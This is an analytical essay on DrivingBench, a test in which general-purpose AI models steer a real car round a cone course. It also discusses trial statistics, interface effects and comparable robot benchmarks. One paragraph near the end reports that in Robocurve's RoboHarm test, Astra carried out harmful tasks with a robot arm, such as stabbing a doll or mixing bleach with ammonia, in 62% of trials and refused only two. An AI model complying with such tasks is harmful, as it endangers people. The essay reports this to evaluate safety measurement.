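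Fifteen vehicles qualified for the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a 142-mile race with a $1 million prize, and none finished. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, getting stuck after 7.3 miles. That was 5% of the course, a slightly smaller share than Sol completed in the parking lot. The results that day made the technology look many years from success.

DARPA repeated the race on 8 October 2005 with 23 vehicles over 132 miles. Five finished, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. All but one of the 23 got further than Sandstorm had the year before.

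Viewers who had been too pessimistic in 2004 could now easily become too optimistic. A person who can drive across a desert all day can certainly drive a taxi, so viewers might assume the same of a car that had driven itself across one. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, exactly fifteen years after Stanley's win.

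Much of the work in those fifteen years concerned things the race had left out. The desert course had no pedestrians, junctions or ordinary traffic, and the organisers gave each team the route as a list of GPS points two hours before the start. The optimists were right about where the field was heading, since Stanley's success was real and the same field eventually produced driverless taxis. But they could not tell from the race how long the remaining work would take.

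General-purpose models might need much less time, since Astra got much further than OpenAI's previous model. But one finish in a parking lot is as poor a basis for predicting when the next milestone will come as Stanley's finish was.

### 134.7 metres and 270 million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analyzed those miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Astra's successful drive covered about a twelfth of a mile, so Waymo's cars had driven more than three billion times as far.

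DrivingBench's runs also needed far more human help than Waymo's. The eleven runs covered 427 metres in total, and the safety driver braked in ten of them, or about once every 43 metres. Waymo's cars covered their miles in real traffic with nobody in the driver's seat.

Distance matters because serious crashes are rare, so a system can drive well for a long time and still not be safe enough. Gault reported that the US road safety regulator had just opened an investigation into comma, the maker of the device the engineers used, after two crashes involving its system killed three people. That system normally does its own driving on public roads at full speed, and most of its trips end without incident. A few minutes in a parking lot could reveal nothing about any driver's risk of crashes like those.

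Waymo's miles and Astra's metres served different purposes. Waymo set out to build a safe driver and needed the miles to show that it had. The engineers wanted to know whether a model that nobody had built for driving could drive at all, so a single finish is interesting even if it is slow and no use as transport. Viewers miss this difference if they see the drive as a poor imitation of a robotaxi or as the start of Waymo's decline.

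A short caption under the video would prevent most of the mistakes in the coverage:

> A general-purpose AI model steered this car round an empty parking lot at less than walking pace. It succeeded on its second try, after a person had to brake on the first. Three other models failed all nine of their tries. A learner driver would finish the same drive in under a minute. The test doesn't show how any of these models would do in traffic or at other kinds of work.

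Kowal's article, which takes three minutes to read, already has nearly everything in that caption except the learner driver.

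## How much one completed course establishes

Nobody steers a car through three turns and into a marked space by luck, so Astra's finish proves that a general-purpose model can do it. But many viewers will also conclude that Astra could do it again, that it drives better than the other three models, or that it can drive in general. The fourth premise of the argument for physical tests is that such conclusions are true, but a single finish is weak support for most of them.

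### How often Astra would finish again

Astra's completion rate is the share of trials in which the car would reach the finish if the engineers repeated the trial many times, each with a new chat and up to three attempts. Ramabadran and colleagues ran one trial, and the car finished. A model with a completion rate of only 2.5% would have a one-in-forty chance of finishing a single trial. Statisticians usually use that chance to set the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so Astra's interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Fable, Grok and Sol each failed their only trial, so their intervals run from 0% to 97.5%.

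More successes would narrow the range. If a model finishes every one of n trials, the lower end of its interval is 0.025^(1/n):

| Trials, all of them successful | Lowest completion rate that fits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 36 | 90% |

The eleven attempts aren't eleven independent trials, because a mistaken idea about where the lane goes can spoil all three attempts in a chat, and a good idea can carry over too. Sol's three scores of 6% might mean that it nearly always fails at the first corner, or that a bad start in this chat affected all three attempts. Telling which explanation is right would require new chats.

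Comparing two models takes more trials than describing one. For the usual 80% power, each model needs about

(1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))² / (p − q)²

trials, where p and q are the two completion rates and m is their average. Telling a rate of 80% from one of 50% takes 39 trials per model, and telling 80% from 70% takes about 290. A coding benchmark with 500 tasks gets that many results from every model in a single run.

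Very large differences are much easier to detect. If Astra finished 80% of its trials and Sol 5%, eight trials each would probably be enough. (The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, so this figure comes from an exact calculation.)

Astra may well drive much better than Sol, but its finish alone is poor evidence of that. If all four models were equally good and exactly one finished, it would be Astra one time in four. The records of how the cars moved are better evidence. Astra got round the first corner on its first attempt, while Sol failed there three times and on its last attempt commanded the car to go straight.

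### First attempts and best attempts

Visitors to the DrivingBench website can rank the models by their best attempt or by their first. The order is the same either way, but the results differ greatly. On first attempts, no model finished, and Fable beat Grok by one percentage point, or about a metre of the course, which is effectively a tie because the GPS has a typical error of 0.9 m. On best attempts, Astra finished, and Fable beat Grok by 34 points, or 43 m.

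Ranking models by their first attempts is more useful to someone deciding whether to let a model do an unfamiliar job unsupervised, because many real mistakes leave no chance to try again. Someone who can supervise the model and let it start over may care more about its best attempt.

Taking the best of several attempts also favors inconsistent models. Suppose two models have the same average score, but one scores about the same every time and the other's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. If the attempts were independent, the second model's best of three would on average be about 17 points above its mean, so it would look clearly better than the first. Fable's scores of 9%, 10% and 45% could show learning, inconsistency or both.

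### How the rules produce the percentages

The score also depends on rules that few viewers will read. If the limit had been 3 m from the centreline instead of 4 m, Astra's first attempt would have scored 17% instead of 49% for the same path. Astra would still have had the best first attempt, because a narrower limit can't raise another model's score, but its lead over Fable would have shrunk from 40 points to about 8.

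If 新智元 reported the lane width correctly, the car was probably outside the cones for a while on that attempt before it came back. The safety driver evidently let it continue, perhaps because nothing solid was nearby.

One engineer's decision not to brake during the swing may have been sensible, but it means the score depends partly on his judgement. If he had braked, Astra would have started its second attempt without having seen most of the long aisle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the engineers worked out the centreline from the cones they could see instead of surveying it. A second person could check such decisions from the videos without knowing which model was driving.

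Even with perfect measurements, 45% of a course would not be 45% of an ability, because the score depends so much on the turns. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has the same chance of getting through every turn and never fails in between. Its chance of finishing then depends heavily on how many turns there are:

| Chance of getting through each turn | Chance of finishing with 3 turns | Chance of finishing with 6 turns |
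|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 2% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 98% | 94% | 89% |

A model that handles 90% of turns is not much more skilled than one that handles 80%, yet it would finish a six-turn course about twice as often. A score of 100% means only that the model finished a course with three turns. Ramabadran and colleagues concede that their measure may not capture the "percent" of driving ability a model has. They plan longer and harder courses, with a measure of progress that scales with them.

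### The car the models had to drive

Astra and Sol both ran in Codex, so the harness can't explain the gap between them, but it could explain some of the gap between either of them and Fable or Grok. Running the same model in two harnesses could test this. Cursor, which ran Grok here, also works with Claude models.

The engineers set every model to "medium" reasoning, but each company decides what that means. Fable typically took more than four times as long as Astra to send a command. A lower setting might have made Fable faster, but perhaps worse at reading the scene. The trials ran in the order Astra, Sol, Fable, Grok, so changes in the light or the phone connection could have favoured one model. Running several trials of each model in random order would tend to even out such effects.

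The car was harder to drive than an ordinary Corolla. Its turning radius at full steering was typically 16 m, whereas a person can turn the wheel much further and get a radius of 5 to 6 m. The engineers designed the turns with openpilot's limits in mind, so the course was possible, as Astra showed. But a model that detected a mistake late often could not correct it, whereas a person could have turned harder.

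The instructions also made the car sound clumsier than it was. The engineers wrote in the prompt that at full steering and 1 m/s, a 90° turn takes about 60 seconds. They had measured this in a single run before the trials, starting from rest. With the radius they later measured, the turn takes about 25 seconds, because a quarter of a circle with a radius of 16 m is π/2 × 16 ≈ 25 m long. The difference is large:

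| Full steering at 1 m/s | According to the prompt | According to later measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Time to turn 90° | 60 s | 25 s |
| Distance covered | 60 m | 25 m |
| Turning radius | 38 m | 16 m |
| Angle turned in 8 s | 12° | 29° |

The wrong steering figure in the prompt may have hurt Fable in particular. The prompt implied that eight seconds of full steering would turn the car 12°, but the car turned more than twice as far. An unexpectedly sharp turn like this on its second attempt led Fable to adopt 30% steering, which was too little for its last corner. One trial can't show whether the wrong figure caused the failure. All four models received the same figure, but it would do more harm to a model that relied more on its instructions.

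The car also exceeded the speed the model commanded when starting from rest. While the car stands still, the Toyota-specific part of openpilot keeps increasing the acceleration it requests because it detects no movement. When the car starts moving, the accumulated request carries it past the commanded speed. First commands for 0.8 to 1.5 m/s produced speeds of 1.6 to 2.4 m/s. The engineers tried to fix this before the trials, but their first attempt changed a different part of the software and had no effect.

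The overshoot is worse for a model that reasons slowly. If each command runs out while the model prepares the next one, the car has to start from rest every time, and the steering also responds more slowly after a stop. Of the 32 commands for a large change in steering, 26 arrived after the car had braked. Fable and Grok never replaced a command that was still running, so the car started from rest with every command they sent. They might have come closer to Astra in a car that started smoothly.

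The first corner, where eight attempts ended, was a left turn. In tests of an earlier version of the controller, the car was slower to turn left than right. At 0.6 m/s it needed about 22.5 m to reach a full left turn and 12 m to reach a full right one. The engineers didn't repeat the measurement with the final version. If the difference remained, most attempts ended at a corner in the direction the car handled worse. Sol's decision to drive straight on would still be a mistake, but the slower left turn could have caused a slightly late command to fail.

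### A different interface would have tested something else

In the first versions of the test, the model drew a route as points measured in metres, a line on the camera image or a chain of curves, and the software turned the wheel to follow it. The engineers abandoned this design because it kept failing. In one development run, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning. The software then rejected a good turn because the car's steering no longer matched the start of the route.

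They also found that the models were poor at judging distances in metres from a picture. A model can learn from steering percentages by comparing the one it requested with the one the car reports a few seconds later, although a percentage describes the world no better than a distance does. The software also stopped rejecting turns that were too tight and instead turned the wheel as far as it would go.

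These changes were reasonable, but they altered what the models had to be good at. Drawing a route mainly requires seeing where the lane goes. Choosing a steering percentage, a speed and a duration also requires predicting how this particular car will respond and how far it will roll before the next command. A model that sees the lane well but responds slowly would probably do better drawing a route. Fable may be such a model, at least by its third attempt. It had worked out which side of the cones to drive on by then, but the car stood still for almost three quarters of that attempt.

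A different interface would not have prevented every failure. Sol treated the cone colours as marking the two edges of the lane, and a route planned that way would have crossed the cones with another interface too. Ramabadran and colleagues did not run controlled comparisons between the interfaces, so the size of the interface's effect is unknown. A useful experiment would keep the car stationary while the model reasons and compare the results with those from the moving car. A large improvement would show that a model had been failing mainly because of the delay, whereas a model that still drove over the cones would have been misinterpreting the scene.

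How the engineers presented the task also affected whether a model agreed to drive, so a score in a test like this can reflect willingness as well as skill.

### What a person would score

A lay audience can make sense of the drive mainly because the engineers estimate that a person would finish the course in well under a minute. They report no timed human run, although one of them drove the car back to the start after every failed attempt and could have timed a lap.

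The estimate is still believable. Covering 127 m in a minute means averaging 2.1 m/s (7.6 km/h), a slow jog, and even at the models' speed limit the course could be finished in about 36 seconds. If a typical person needed 45 seconds, Astra took about six times as long to reach the finish zone, at 4 minutes 44 seconds.

That comparison is between an ordinary driver and a model with much worse equipment. The person can look out of the side windows and feel the car begin to turn. Astra's cameras could not capture the ground right in front of the car, beside it or behind it.

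A fairer human reference would be someone sitting at a laptop, asking for pictures and typing steering percentages. That person would probably need several minutes too, and might well drive over the cones the first time. The result would show how much of the gap comes from the apparatus and how much from the models. An ordinary lap would still be needed to show how the model compares with someone driving normally, which is what most viewers want to know. Both would be easy to measure.

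### What the test measures

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A spelling test has high construct validity as a test of spelling but very low validity as a test of intelligence. Anyone judging the validity of DrivingBench therefore has to first say which ability it is supposed to measure.

Many tests of AI driving ask a model questions about pictures of traffic, and a model can sometimes answer without using the picture. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* describes a test of 12 vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, on DriveBench, a set of 19,200 images and more than 20,000 questions. The models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or hints in the wording, especially when the images were degraded or missing. A high score on such questions is therefore weak evidence that a model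 can see the road.

The marking can also be at fault. According to *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a model built for driving, existing question sets include many reference answers that nobody could work out from the pictures alone. Some also give marks for wording that resembles the reference answer, though a differently worded answer may be just as good.

Other tests compare the path a program plans with the path a human driver took. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains how this can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the human drove straight ahead at 10 m/s for four seconds. A program that plans to stay in the lane at 7 m/s ends up 12 m behind, with an average error of 6 m. A program that plans to swerve 3 m sideways, off the road, gets a better score because its average error is 1.5 m.

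Recorded drives are also often too easy a test. In nuScenes, a widely used collection, the car only has to keep going straight in about three quarters of the moments used for testing. A program given the car's speed and position but no information about the road can predict the human driver's path about as well as far more elaborate programs.

DrivingBench avoids most of these problems because the model's commands move a real car and the car's position determines the score. Sol's accurate explanations of its mistakes would have earned marks on a written test, but they didn't raise its score here.

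On a fixed course, the car always starts from the same place, pointing the same way, so a list of commands that worked once could in principle work again with the cameras covered. The irregular starts would probably throw such a list off, but a model that had memorised the course would still need much less vision than one seeing it for the first time. The engineers have published the pictures, commands and GPS tracks from every attempt, and these could end up in the training data of future models, much as the answers to SWE-bench did. Moving the cones before each trial, or laying out the course as a mirror image, would guard against memorisation.

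Astra's finish in September remains good evidence about its vision. To get through the half of the course that was new to it, Astra had to tell from still pictures where the lane went. This shows that Astra could read a cone course in an empty lot at walking pace or slower, but it shows little about how precisely Astra sees, because the lane was more than four times as wide as the car.

Finishing the course is weaker evidence that Astra can plan under delay. Astra coped with the delay largely by driving slowly and letting the car stop, which is sensible in a parking lot but doesn't show that it could control a car that has to keep moving.

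Mahns described the drive as "an interesting demonstration of potential emergent capabilities", meaning abilities the model wasn't specifically trained for. In the same remarks, reported by Slashdot, he pointed out that a model could fail a turn and on its next try manage both that turn and others it had not seen, as Astra did. Astra also wrote that it would drive more slowly and then did so, which is better evidence that it learned from failure than its higher score.

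Still, if Astra succeeds about half the time, it might have finished on its second attempt without learning anything. To find out, the engineers could compare second attempts in the same chat with first attempts in new chats. They could also let a model try again without asking it to reflect. If it improved just as much, the written reflection would have made no difference.

The drive is not evidence that the same set-up could drive on a road. Roads have many things a parking lot lacks, but the delay alone would make the set-up unusable there. At 50 km/h, a car travels 68 m in the 4.9 seconds that Astra typically took to send a command, which is more than half the length of the course. Driving at that speed would need a faster model, or other software to handle the next few seconds while the language model makes slower decisions. Either change would create a different system, whose performance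 can't be inferred from the cone course.

The engineers also make the broader claim that the abilities holding the models back matter for other physical tasks. This is plausible but needs evidence from other tasks. If driving depends on a general ability to see, plan and act, models that drive well should also tend to do well at tasks such as moving objects with a robot arm. If their ranks on the two tasks were unrelated, the driving score would mostly reflect how well a model suited this particular car, interface and set of cones.

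### What better evidence would cost

The models' fees are a small part of the cost. The four trials used $15.40 of tokens and about 18.5 minutes of recorded driving. If further trials went the same way, 39 for each model would use about $600 of tokens and take 12 hours of driving. Resetting the car after each of the expected 429 attempts would add 36 hours, at five minutes per reset.

The safety driver would be on duty for all 48 hours and, at September's rate, would have to brake about 390 times, whereas a coding benchmark can run overnight unattended. Each intervention is fairly safe at less than 3 m/s in an empty lot, but attention wanders over that many hours. The longer and harder courses the engineers want would leave less room for error if they were also faster.

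The software is free, but anyone who wants to repeat the test also needs a compatible car, a comma device, a private space and a willing driver. For privacy and safety reasons, the engineers have not said where the parking lot is, so other groups will have to build their own courses. They can't compare their percentages directly with the published ones, but they can check whether Astra still beats Sol, and that result would be more convincing on a new course than on the original one.

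They may also find the equipment harder to get. The US regulator NHTSA opened its investigation of comma on the day the engineers announced DrivingBench. According to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, the investigation covers about 30,000 devices of three generations, including the comma four that the engineers used. It concerns five crashes, including the two fatal ones, in which cars fitted with the devices hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. The crashes also injured eleven people.

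NHTSA has confirmed that the system was "on or engaged" in several of the crashes, but a device can be on without steering. The investigation is preliminary and may end without any action. In one fatal crash, the device appeared to be running third-party software, according to comma. Nothing in the case suggests that slow tests in a closed parking lot are dangerous. But comma cancelled its first product in 2016 after pressure from NHTSA. If it had to withdraw these devices too, researchers would lose a cheap way to connect a language model to an ordinary car.

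Simulation is much cheaper than testing with a real car. KE:SAI, a research group, is organising a driving competition with Nvidia and a Hong Kong laboratory in which every program drives through the same realistic simulated scenes. The group argues that steady progress requires experiments other researchers can repeat, with fixed rules and unseen test scenes. It also has a real research vehicle, because problems such as sensor noise and poor calibration are hard to study without one. A simulated parking lot could give each model hundreds of trials on different courses, but it would leave out some of what made the Corolla difficult unless its designers knew to include the jerky starts and slow steering.

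Ramabadran and colleagues also want to vary how long the models reason in their planned repeat trials, and to include some models whose weights anyone can download. Some of this work would need fewer than 39 trials per model. Eight trials each for Astra and Sol would be enough to detect a very large difference, and would involve about 40 attempts if the trials went as they did in September. The tokens would cost less than $90. With about an hour of driving and five minutes between attempts, two people could finish in a long afternoon.

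## Other tests in which general models control machines

Ramabadran and colleagues claim that their results matter beyond driving, but only tests with other machines can check this. General models have also controlled robot arms, robot dogs, a household robot and a drone. There are also easier driving tests, which help to show what using a real car adds.

### From a theory test to a real car

*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces DriveQA, a version for AI models of the written test that learner drivers in the United States must pass to get a licence. A language model drafted 26,000 multiple-choice questions from the official handbooks of all fifty states and Washington, DC, and people checked them. Another 448,000 questions come with pictures of traffic signs or of cars meeting at a junction. The main score is the share of correct answers.

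The models knew the basic rules but often got speed limits, alcohol limits and complicated right-of-way questions wrong. Wei and colleagues say a trained person can score 100%. The models in their text test were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do much better.

DriveQA can reveal gaps in a model's knowledge of traffic rules that the cone course can't, because the parking lot had no signs, junctions or other traffic. But DriveQA can't detect when a model breaks a rule it knows, as Sol did with the cones. Its questions are also independent, so a wrong answer to one doesn't make the next harder.

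One programmer built a browser game in which models steer a car through a slalom by taking screenshots and pressing keys. Passing a gate earns ten points, hitting a cone loses ten, and leaving the road ends the run. The car keeps rolling while the model reasons, so the game tests whether it can react in time. One model crept forward cautiously, then ran over a cone it thought it was going round. The game shows the car from above, so it can't test whether a model can find a lane from behind a windscreen.

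Realistic simulators show the driver's view. In the competition that KE:SAI is helping to organise, each action moves the simulated car and changes the next picture, so small mistakes can build up and a good program can recover from them. The score penalises collisions, leaving the road and failing to make progress. The thousands of test scenes come from ten countries and can include traffic situations that would be dangerous to stage with a real car.

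The competition is for programs trained to drive. They must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory, far too little for a frontier model, and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second. At that rate, a program would produce 49 plans in the 4.9 seconds Astra typically took to send one command. Ramabadran and colleagues note that earlier simulator tests of this kind mostly used models trained for driving or small general-purpose ones.

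| Test | What earns marks | Errors it can expose | Errors it can't expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory test | Correct answers | Not knowing a rule or a sign | Knowing a rule and breaking it, reacting late |
| Slalom game | Gates passed without hitting cones | Late reactions, poor steering | Misreading a road from the driver's seat |
| Realistic simulator | Progress without collisions | Mistakes that build up, including in traffic | Quirks of a real car that nobody simulated |
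| Cone course in a real car | Distance along the course | Misreading a real scene, mishandling a sluggish car | Not knowing signs, priority or how to treat other traffic |

The real car therefore differs from the other three tests in more than difficulty. It covers less of driving than the theory test or a good simulator, but it adds the behaviour of an actual machine, including its quirks.

### What the model does and what other software does

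A general model can contribute to a robot's movements in three quite different roles:

- As a controller, it looks at the scene and chooses each action while the robot is working.
- As a programmer, it writes software that then runs the robot without it.
- As an assistant, it helps a person who does the programming or the steering.

A video of the robot may look the same in all three cases. If Astra had spent an hour writing a program that finds cones and steers between them, and that program had driven the Corolla round the course in 40 seconds, the video would look more impressive than the real one. But it would be evidence that Astra can program, not that it can judge a bend from a picture or cope with its own delay in responding. If an engineer had written the program with Astra's help, the drive would show only what the two could do together, and the engineer might have been able to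 write it without Astra.

It also matters how much of the control other software handles. At the lowest level, the model sets the force at every joint. At a higher level, it chooses where a gripper should go or how fast a robot dog should walk, and other software works out the joint movements. At the highest level, it gives an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" to a network trained for such jobs. DrivingBench is in the middle, because the models chose steering and speed but openpilot operated the motors.

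### The same models on different robots

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) varied both the robot and the level of control. They tested twelve models from five companies, including six versions of Anthropic's Claude, mainly in simulation. The models acted as controllers in some tests and as programmers in others.

| Robot and task | What the model did | Best result |
|---|---|---|
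| Humanoid, standing up from the floor | Set joint forces, wrote a program or trained a network | No model succeeded |
| Robot dog, keeping its balance | Wrote a program | Nearly two seconds |
| Arm, 40 kitchen tasks | Chose each movement of the gripper | 5.5% of runs |
| Robot dog, 11 navigation tasks | Gave walking speeds to a trained network | 54 points out of 100 |

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of 200 runs (5.5%), so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. On ten of the tasks, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a pointer over the camera image to find out what was at a given spot and how far away it was. The robot and the tasks had not changed, so much of the model's difficulty was evidently in locating things.

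Berman and colleagues also paused the simulation while a model worked out its next move, because controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second and the models could send only one every few seconds. Pausing helps distinguish mistakes caused by slow reactions from other mistakes, a distinction DrivingBench doesn't make. Even with the pauses, the models couldn't get the humanoid to stand, so delay was not their only problem.

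The highest level of control produced the most misleading successes. Berman and colleagues paired each general model with MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the general model could accept, change or replace it. Every general model completed far more kitchen tasks this way than on its own, but MolmoAct did better still without a supervisor. Someone watching the arm put a plate on the stove would naturally credit the general model, even though its supervision made success less likely on average.

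Supervision did help on three new tasks that MolmoAct always failed alone. Several of the general models did better on these, so those successes can be credited to them. A viewer can't tell whether a general model contributed to a success without knowing how MolmoAct does by itself.

One navigation task is relevant to the concern that a model could memorise the parking-lot course. The model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to list all its commands in advance, without a camera. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run, so a model can learn a short fixed route without camera images. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 finished, even after twenty practice runs.

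The researchers also tried some tasks on a real robot dog. The results generally matched the simulation, but features of the building caused some additional failures. Grok 4.1 Fast had to find a table marked with a blue X, saw the table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 steered the robot into a small rubbish bin that the model had judged to be out of the way, and the robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres. None of the models could complete a loop of the office corridors, a task any visitor could do.

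### A robot dog, a beach ball and a drone

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested Claude as an assistant. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, were randomly split into two teams of four. Only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally with nobody steering.

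The team with Claude completed seven of the eight steps, and the other team completed six. Neither team got the robot dog to fetch the ball by itself. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which held up the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. There was only one team on each side, so much of the difference could be due to who was on which team.

At one point the robot dog sped towards the other team's table. Claude had written most of the control program, but the team caused this by telling the dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the table was less than five metres away.

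Ilie, Freeman and Troy (June 2026) reported on a second *Project Fetch*, in which Claude did the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved Claude's commands. The times below are for the four steps that both human teams had finished.

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Four people without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Four people with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
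| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The last row can't be compared directly with the one above it, because it used a different model and no people took part. A team using Opus 4.7 might have been almost as fast, but nobody tested one. The times also don't measure how well Claude itself can control a robot, since the programs it wrote operated the dog.

Those programs still couldn't fetch the ball. They got the dog behind it and knocked it roughly towards home, but without enough control. The 2025 volunteers had done better steering the dog by hand, nudging the ball back after some practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched it. The table suggests that Claude had improved enormously at the programming steps in a year, though someone who saw only the dog chasing the ball would barely notice.

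Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* shows that a drone can visibly fail a task even when the model that wrote its software can do parts of it. Models wrote software to fly a drone around an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, split the job into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, recognising the person, and following them. A model passed a part if its software did at least as well as software that Andon Labs' staff had written with AI help.

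The best model, Claude Fable 5, could match this baseline on every part except building the map, though its average run did so on only three of the five parts. On the real drone, its software followed a person more closely than the baseline software did, but it also flew the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. The separate scores show that the problem was the map, though most people who saw the crash would conclude that the model couldn't make a drone fly properly.

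### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used general models as high-level controllers for a small wheeled robot with a camera but no arms. A model could send the robot to a point on a map, and the robot's own software planned the route and avoided obstacles. The model could also take photographs, turn the robot and exchange messages with people in the building.

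In the first of six tasks, the full errand, the robot went to the kitchen for butter, delivered it to someone and returned to its charger. The other five tested parts of the errand, such as working out which package held the butter, noticing that the recipient had moved, and waiting until they had taken the butter. Each model tried each task five times.

| Model | Full errand | Average over six tasks | Successful runs out of 30 |
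|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 40% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 37% | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 30% | 9 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 0% | 27% | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 23% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 7% | 2 |

The full errand is the easiest result to understand, but four of the models tied on it, each completing it in two of five tries. Their averages differ only slightly, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first by a single run. Sharrock and colleagues also attributed some of Claude's runs to luck, because the robot had drifted round the right corner after several failed attempts to drive through walls.

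Unlike the driving test, Butter-Bench includes a human baseline. Three people controlled the robot through a web page with the same tools as the models, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. They averaged 95%, so the robot and its controls allowed a much better score than 40%. They were slower than the models because the designers had built the tools for language models.

Many of the failures are easy to understand. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, and six seconds later it was driving back to its charger without waiting for anyone to take the butter. No model noticed that the recipient had moved. These models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

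### A block in a bowl and a puzzle piece in a slot

Robocurve, a start-up backed by Y Combinator, tests AI models on real robots and publishes its work as open source, according to the investor's profile, *Robocurve*. In September 2026 it reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot arm. 金融界's *GPT-6 Astra有害任务完成率62%，机械臂拼图仅成功2次* (2026) gives the main results: Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts and fitted a puzzle piece into its slot in 2 of 20.

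Twenty runs are too few to measure either success rate precisely. The 95% interval is 75% to almost 100% for the block and 1% to 32% for the puzzle piece. These intervals are far enough apart to show that Astra was much better at the block.

Both jobs look like games for a toddler, and a viewer who had seen only the block would probably have expected Astra to manage the puzzle too. This is a problem for the premise that people already know how hard everyday physical tasks are. They know how hard the two jobs are for a person, but that knowledge would have misled them about how hard each was for the same model using the same kind of machine.

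虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) attributes the difference to fine contact and force. In these tests, Astra looked through cameras and chose where the gripper should go, while ordinary software calculated the joint angles. That is enough to drop a block into a wide bowl, but a person fitting a puzzle piece feels it catch on the edge and shifts it slightly. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that general-purpose agents handle objects well enough when the main difficulty is planning.

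Results on a single robot can also change with the level of control. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. When Astra chose the movements from what it saw, it picked the right object in 90% of runs on the harder of two tests. When it had only text descriptions and a menu of ready-made movements, it scored 25% on the easier one. Berman and colleagues generally got better results at higher levels of control, but a higher level evidently doesn't help if it takes away information the model needs.

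The most widely shared evidence about Astra and robots was a painting. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, with a good result after five iterations. The painting shows that Astra can do something striking with an arm, but not how often. A success rate of "nineteen out of twenty" is just as easy to understand and also shows how reliable the model is.

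Robocurve's other test, RoboHarm, gives models harmful tasks to do with a real arm, such as stabbing a baby doll or mixing bleach with ammonia. Astra completed 62% of 100 trials, and posts about the result drew millions of views within a day. Ramabadran and colleagues report that it refused only two, so most of the 38 trials it didn't complete must have failed for other reasons. Even a simple completion rate can therefore mislead, because it depends on skill as well as willingness. A clumsier model could look safer without being any less willing.

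### What a viewer can learn from each test

| Test | What a viewer sees | Is the difficulty familiar? | Score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude plays robotics | Mostly simulated robots | For some tasks, such as walking to a marked table | Composite, best model 0.389 | None reported |
| Project Fetch | A robot dog near a beach ball | Fetching is, connecting to sensors isn't | Steps completed and time taken | Two teams of four |
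| Drone-Bench | A drone following a person | Following is, building a 3D map isn't | Share of a baseline, for five parts | Software by people using AI |
| Butter-Bench | A small robot on an errand | Yes | Average completion of six tasks | 95%, with the same tools |
| Robocurve's arm test | An arm moving a small object | For people, yes | Successes out of 20 | None needed for most viewers |

Robocurve's results are the easiest to understand, followed closely by those for Butter-Bench's full errand. As with the Corolla drive, a viewer can describe success without learning how the scoring works. Both tests also repeat each task, so they measure how often a model succeeds, which a single finished drive can't show.

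*Claude plays robotics* reports a composite score of 0.389, which averages results over robots and tasks that have little in common and leaves out the navigation tasks. Specialists can use the score to compare generations of models, but to anyone else it means no more than a SWE-bench percentage, even though every run involved a robot moving. Non-specialists can understand the result of a physical test only if it is reported for a task they recognise.

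### Whether the same models come out on top

There is very little data so far on whether the models that drive best are also the best at controlling robots. Butter-Bench and *Claude plays robotics* tested older models, none of which drove the Corolla.

Blanco (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Robots*, reports that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 at basic tasks in Robocurve's test, and that a run cost $0.94 with Astra and $2.12 with Fable. His article wrongly treats Robocurve as part of OpenAI, so it is not a strong source. In the drone test, Fable 5 beat a field that included GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fable 5.1 also beat Sol on the cone course. Both comparisons agree with the driving test, but two comparisons would both agree by chance one time in four, and the one with Sol uses Fable 5 in one test and Fable 5.1 in the other.

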